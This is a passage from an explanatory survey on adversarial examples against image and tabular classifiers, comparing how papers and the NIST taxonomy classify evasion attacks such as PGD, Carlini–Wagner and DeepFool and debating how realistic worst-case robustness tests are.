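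Silva's group combines its results in a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. With the rule-following attacks, the model scored 65 on average and 13 when only the strongest attack for each objective counted. The average includes ZOO's complete failure, so the 13 is closer to the usual practice of counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds. With the original attacks, the scores were 83 and 73, which could lead a user to trust a fragile model. Even the 73 is hard to interpret, because the group adjusts only two of the score's three parts for realism. The third still counts an 81% relative loss of accuracy that came mostly from impossible records.

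### Which changes attackers need

Images have fewer rules, but attackers may still have no reason to keep their changes small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or system whose attackers would need to make changes that people could not notice, and found no compelling case. Yet well over fifty recent papers on defences had used small ℓp perturbations of a randomly chosen input.

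In their examples, attackers have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because viewers who want to see the match will tolerate the cropping. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes less skill than designing the adversarial stickers that researchers have tested on real signs. An intruder trying to get past a guarded door would prefer a disguise that fools both the guard and the camera over printed spectacle frames that fool only the camera. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change can help by giving an attacker deniability or more time before discovery, though the attacker can do without it.

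They also tested Mądry's MNIST network, which had resisted ℓ∞ attacks well. When they altered only background pixels, leaving the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched, the network's accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which needed no access to the weights or training data, drew lines at random angles across the image and found an error after a median of six queries. These changes are far outside the ℓ∞ budget, so they don't contradict Mądry's result, but they show that a network can have a high ℓ∞ score and still have no robustness against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible.

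Gilmer's group also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier. Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training, so an attacker would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with this part of the argument. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and on whether other models share them. FGSM directly finds an error on most undefended models. He proposed weighting ordinary and robust accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a robustly trained network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers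 using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Small-norm robustness may still indicate how well a network handles some inputs that no attacker has designed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, presents theoretical and experimental evidence that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same cause. That link does not imply, however, that a network with small-norm robustness would withstand lines drawn across a digit.

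### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue from case studies that actual attackers use simple tactics. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues report finding no real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector returned uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

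This sample could have missed some gradient attacks. A collection of uncertain cases might include the results of minimum-norm attacks, but not the confident errors that PGD tends to produce. An incident database is also limited, because it contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

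The same group's evidence about complete systems is a stronger challenge to the usual tests. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the system does not respond immediately. It would therefore be hard to collect the labels that an attack like HopSkipJump needs. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues make a similar point in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, where they note that researchers study models in isolation, although in practice the models are parts of larger systems.

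Query counts also don't measure the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese's group reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

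Researchers on network intrusion have taken up this argument. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews had ignored how deployed models change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an intruder lacks the detector's gradients and cannot easily query it, and that the features are correlated and constrained. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their small benefit in this field. The detectors could still be vulnerable, because an attacker may not need gradients. A2PM changed most of Silva's predictions without them, although it had query access and may have produced unusable traffic.

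### The worst case as a property of the model

A developer can accept this evidence about attackers and still want worst-case tests, because a model's true robust accuracy at a given budget does not depend on who currently attacks it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against real adversaries as only one of three common reasons to measure robustness. Another is to measure progress that ordinary accuracy does not capture. Small perturbations can reduce a network that outperforms people to random guessing, which suggests that the network makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats error under attack as a simpler substitute for the real goal of good worst-case behaviour in high-stakes uses.

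Attackers' habits can also change. Apruzzese's group assumes that attackers choose the easiest method that works. If so, gradient-based attacks become more attractive once a defence stops simpler ones. Testing only against today's tactics would not measure how the model performs after that change.

This reply works best for images, where a model that fails under small perturbations also fails against an attacker who is allowed larger ones. It is weaker for tabular data, where the worst perturbation within a norm budget may produce an impossible record.

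*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) points out that a worst-case score also ignores how common successful perturbations are. Suppose that, for every image, one in ten allowed perturbations fools one model and one in a billion fools another. Both models have a robust accuracy of 0%. An attacker who can follow gradients may break either quickly, but one who guesses, as Apruzzese's evidence suggests most do, would need about ten attempts against the first and about a billion against the second.

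## How surveys and standards sort the attacks

Anyone who reports a robustness test has to say which attacks they ran, but published classifications name them differently. Sen (2026), in *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the usual distinction between gradient-based and optimisation-based attacks, while other recent works group the same attacks into different families.

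| Work | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen | Gradient-based | Optimisation-based | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient-based | Optimisation-based | Based on decision-boundary analysis |
| *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* | Gradient-based | Gradient-based | – |
| Cinà and colleagues | Gradient-based, fixed-budget | Gradient-based, minimum-norm | Gradient-based, minimum-norm |
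| Vassilev and colleagues | Optimisation-based | Optimisation-based | Optimisation-based |

Three of these works classify the Carlini–Wagner attack as optimisation-based and the other two classify it as gradient-based, mostly because they define the labels differently.

### What the labels mean in each work

Sen defines an optimisation-based attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, which is the minimum-norm problem. The definition is clear, but the name fits PGD equally well, because PGD also solves an optimisation problem. Sen says optimisation-based attacks need more computation because of their "iterative optimization procedures", although PGD is iterative too.

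Liu and colleagues, who proposed the attack SDM, add a third family for DeepFool. They consider gradient-based attacks easier to understand and program because these need only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. However, they list FAB and the elastic-net attack (EAD) as gradient-based. FAB follows the decision boundary and corrects a weakness of DeepFool. Cinà and colleagues describe EAD as a minimum-norm attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's logit loss. Liu and colleagues therefore put DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner in separate families, but group the closely related FAB and EAD with PGD.

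A boundary-based family would also overlap with the optimisation-based one. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Cinà's table lists its optimiser as L-BFGS-B, the version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within limits.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* uses "gradient-based" mainly to describe the attacker's access. It considers attackers who can compute the target's exact gradients, attackers who have only a surrogate model, and attackers who can only send queries. PGD and Carlini–Wagner are grouped together because both need exact gradients. The paper also describes Carlini–Wagner as formulating the attack as an optimisation problem, which is consistent with using "gradient-based" to describe access.

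Older surveys also treat the gradient-based and optimisation-based categories as compatible. *Security Matters* (2018) puts L-BFGS under "The Optimization Attacks", just after noting that most white-box attacks need a derivative of the model. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023), a student's course paper, sorts attacks in eleven ways. One is by optimisation strategy, which is either gradients, as in FGSM and PGD, or evolutionary search, as in an attack that changes a single pixel. Gradient-based attacks are thus one kind of optimisation here.

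### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy to give researchers and security staff a common vocabulary. It is voluntary guidance meant to inform later standards. They first separate predictive from generative AI, then sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner are the same on all these dimensions. Each is an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model to produce a wrong answer, and each requires control of the test data and full knowledge of the model. Evasion has the code NISTAML.022 and black-box evasion has NISTAML.025, but individual white-box methods have no codes. A security team that recorded its tests with these codes would therefore enter a single FGSM step and a full Carlini–Wagner search under the same code.

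Vassilev et al. distinguish between algorithms only in their text on white-box attacks. Its first heading, "Optimization-based methods", covers L-BFGS, Biggio's attack, FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD. They have no separate class for gradient-based attacks, and describe FGSM as a single iteration of gradient descent on the attacker's optimisation problem.

Two other passages show that they use the label "optimisation-based" broadly, for attacks that an algorithm computes as opposed to simple image editing. In the part on defences, they describe masking gradients as a way to protect against optimisation-based attacks, so the label must include attacks that follow gradients. In a case study of phishing pages, they contrast optimisation-based attacks with cropping, masking and blurring.

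This usage is consistent but too broad to help an evaluator choose between white-box attacks. Neighbouring headings also overlap with it. Universal perturbations, each of which fools a model on most images, have their own heading even though researchers find them by repeated optimisation. The black-box part includes attacks that use zeroth-order, discrete and Bayesian optimisation.

### The attacks without the labels

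The table below describes ten attacks without using either label. Its first three rows are standard gradient-based attacks in the two-way division, and the next two are standard optimisation-based ones. The step counts are typical settings that an evaluator can change.

| Attack | Problem | Loss | Solver | Steps | Norm | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed budget | Cross-entropy | One step along the gradient's sign | 1 | ℓ∞ | White-box |
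| PGD | Fixed budget | Cross-entropy | Gradient steps with projection | 7 to 100 per run | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | White-box |
| APGD | Fixed budget | Cross-entropy or DLR | PGD with momentum and automatic step size | 100 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | White-box |
| L-BFGS | Minimum norm | Cross-entropy | L-BFGS, with a search over c | Many for each c | ℓ2 | White-box |
| Carlini–Wagner | Minimum norm | Logit difference | Adam, with a search over c | Up to 10,000 for each c | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | White-box |
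| DeepFool | Minimum norm | Logit difference | Steps to an approximate linear boundary | Usually under 3 | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | White-box |
| DDN | Minimum norm | Cross-entropy | Gradient steps with an adjustable length limit | 100 to 1,000 | ℓ2 | White-box |
| ZOO | Minimum norm | Logit difference | Descent on estimated gradients | Many | ℓ2 | Scores |
| Square Attack | Fixed budget | Score difference | Random search | Up to 5,000 queries | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Scores |
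| HopSkipJump | Minimum norm | None | Steps along an estimated boundary direction | Many | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Labels |

For the first five attacks, the two labels correspond exactly to the problem being solved. The labels also give some indication of the solver and the computation required, since L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner both repeat their search for several values of the constant c. DeepFool and DDN are exceptions because they solve the minimum-norm problem without c, in far fewer steps.

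The labels don't show which loss an attack uses. L-BFGS uses the same loss as FGSM and PGD, and APGD's DLR loss is a rescaled version of Carlini and Wagner's logit difference. This omission is serious because Croce and Hein's tests showed that changing the loss can matter more than automating the step size.

### Attacks that cross the line

PGD with a Carlini–Wagner loss, DDN, and APGD with a search over budgets combine features from both sides of the two-way division. The linear classifier from the first section shows how they relate. Its input has a score of 1.4, and each unit of ℓ2 movement towards the boundary lowers it by 5.

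With an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, PGD moves the input by the full 0.4 and reaches a score of −0.6. The result is the same with cross-entropy or the logit difference, because both gradients point the same way here. The Carlini–Wagner attack also uses the logit difference but stops at a distance of 0.28, where the score is zero. PGD with a Carlini–Wagner loss therefore still behaves like PGD on this classifier. On a network with several classes, changing the loss can change the attack's direction, but the attack still searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget.

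Like PGD, DDN uses cross-entropy and steps along the input gradient, but its adjustable length limit brings its result close to the Carlini–Wagner result of 0.28. Cinà and colleagues describe DDN and FMN as applying the fixed-budget formulation with a budget that changes during the run.

An evaluator can reach the same distance with unmodified APGD by searching over budgets. With this search, APGD tied with DDN in AttackBench's ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10. "Fixed-budget" and "minimum-norm" therefore sometimes describe how an evaluator uses an attack better than they describe the attack itself.

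### The case for keeping the two labels

The labels are useful in teaching because each category has a simple attack to start from. For gradient-based attacks, a student can derive FGSM from a linear approximation in a few lines, then reach PGD by repeating the step and projecting the result. For optimisation-based attacks, the student can start with L-BFGS, which penalises distance, and move on to Carlini–Wagner, which uses a better loss.

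The labels "gradient-based" and "optimisation-based" also reflect how the attacks developed. BIM, PGD and APGD developed from FGSM, while Carlini–Wagner replaced the loss and optimiser of the L-BFGS attack. Many papers use the labels, so readers need to know them.

For these standard attacks, the labels also roughly indicate how much computation an attack needs and what it produces. A Carlini–Wagner search can take 200,000 steps per image, while a PGD run may take 100. With the usual settings, Carlini–Wagner stops just across the decision boundary, whereas PGD tends to use the whole perturbation budget and produce a more confident error. Sen considers optimisation-based attacks particularly relevant for attackers willing to use more resources to achieve a high success rate.

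Newer attacks make this guide less reliable. DeepFool usually takes fewer steps than PGD. Mądry's strongest MNIST test, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, needed 2,000 gradient computations per image, while DDN can succeed with 100. The Carlini–Wagner attack can also produce confident errors if the attacker raises κ.

### The case for replacing them

The labels can mislead an evaluator who wants a varied set of attacks. An evaluator who picks one attack of each type might choose PGD and L-BFGS. Both use cross-entropy, so both are likely to fail on a network trained with defensive distillation, whose cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. Two gradient-based APGD runs, one with cross-entropy and one with a logit loss, would reveal that defence's weakness.

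They also make claims about robustness ambiguous. "Robust to gradient-based attacks" covers Carlini–Wagner under the definition in the reinforcement-learning paper, but not under Sen's.

Attacks can be described more precisely by their parts. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks them into interchangeable components, such as the loss, the norm, the use of random restarts and an optional saliency map, which adjusts the gradient. The Carlini–Wagner loss is one of four losses to choose from. Combining the components in different ways produces a very large set of attacks, most of them previously unknown and too many for two labels to distinguish.

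Cinà and colleagues take a similar approach with one general algorithm for most fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks:

1. Choose a starting perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Adjust the gradient to suit the norm, for example by rescaling it or taking its sign.
4. Update the perturbation, and correct it if necessary.
5. Adjust the step size and return to step 2.
6. After the last iteration, return the best perturbation found.

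They conclude that most existing attacks are similar or almost identical. For example, PGD and DDN differ mainly in how they treat the gradient and whether the perturbation limit can change.

Describing attacks by their parts fails if the list leaves out parts that matter. Cinà's table has no column for the number of steps, so it gives identical entries to FGSM, which takes one step, and BIM, which takes several. The difference matters because networks trained to resist one-step attacks can fail completely against iterative ones. The table also lists L-BFGS under ℓ∞, although Szegedy's group formulated the problem in ℓ2. A full list of parts is also too long for everyday use.

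Describing each attack by the problem it solves, the loss it uses and the access it needs to the model would avoid most of the confusion. For example, PGD with a Carlini–Wagner loss is a white-box, fixed-budget attack with a logit loss. "Gradient-based" and "optimisation-based" could still name the two lines of research that began with FGSM and L-BFGS, but they are too ambiguous to describe how a model was tested.

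### Transferability and adversarial training

Transferability is a property of adversarial examples, not a way of computing them, but published taxonomies can make transfer attacks look like another family. Sen discusses them at the same heading level as gradient-based and optimisation-based attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues give transferability its own subsection.

A transfer attack can use any white-box attack to craft adversarial examples on a surrogate model, so a full description should name that white-box attack. Access to the target still limits the choice of algorithm. An attacker who sees only the target's labels cannot run PGD directly on the target and needs either a surrogate or a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump.

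Adversarial training uses attacks, but both Vassilev's group and Sen classify it as a defence. Like data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, it puts altered inputs into the training set, but the developer adds them and keeps their correct labels.

The developer can generate these inputs with many of the attacks in the table, and researchers have used FGSM, PGD and DDN. The attack, the norm and the budget all affect how much protection the training gives, so "adversarially trained" is an incomplete description of a network unless all three are specified.
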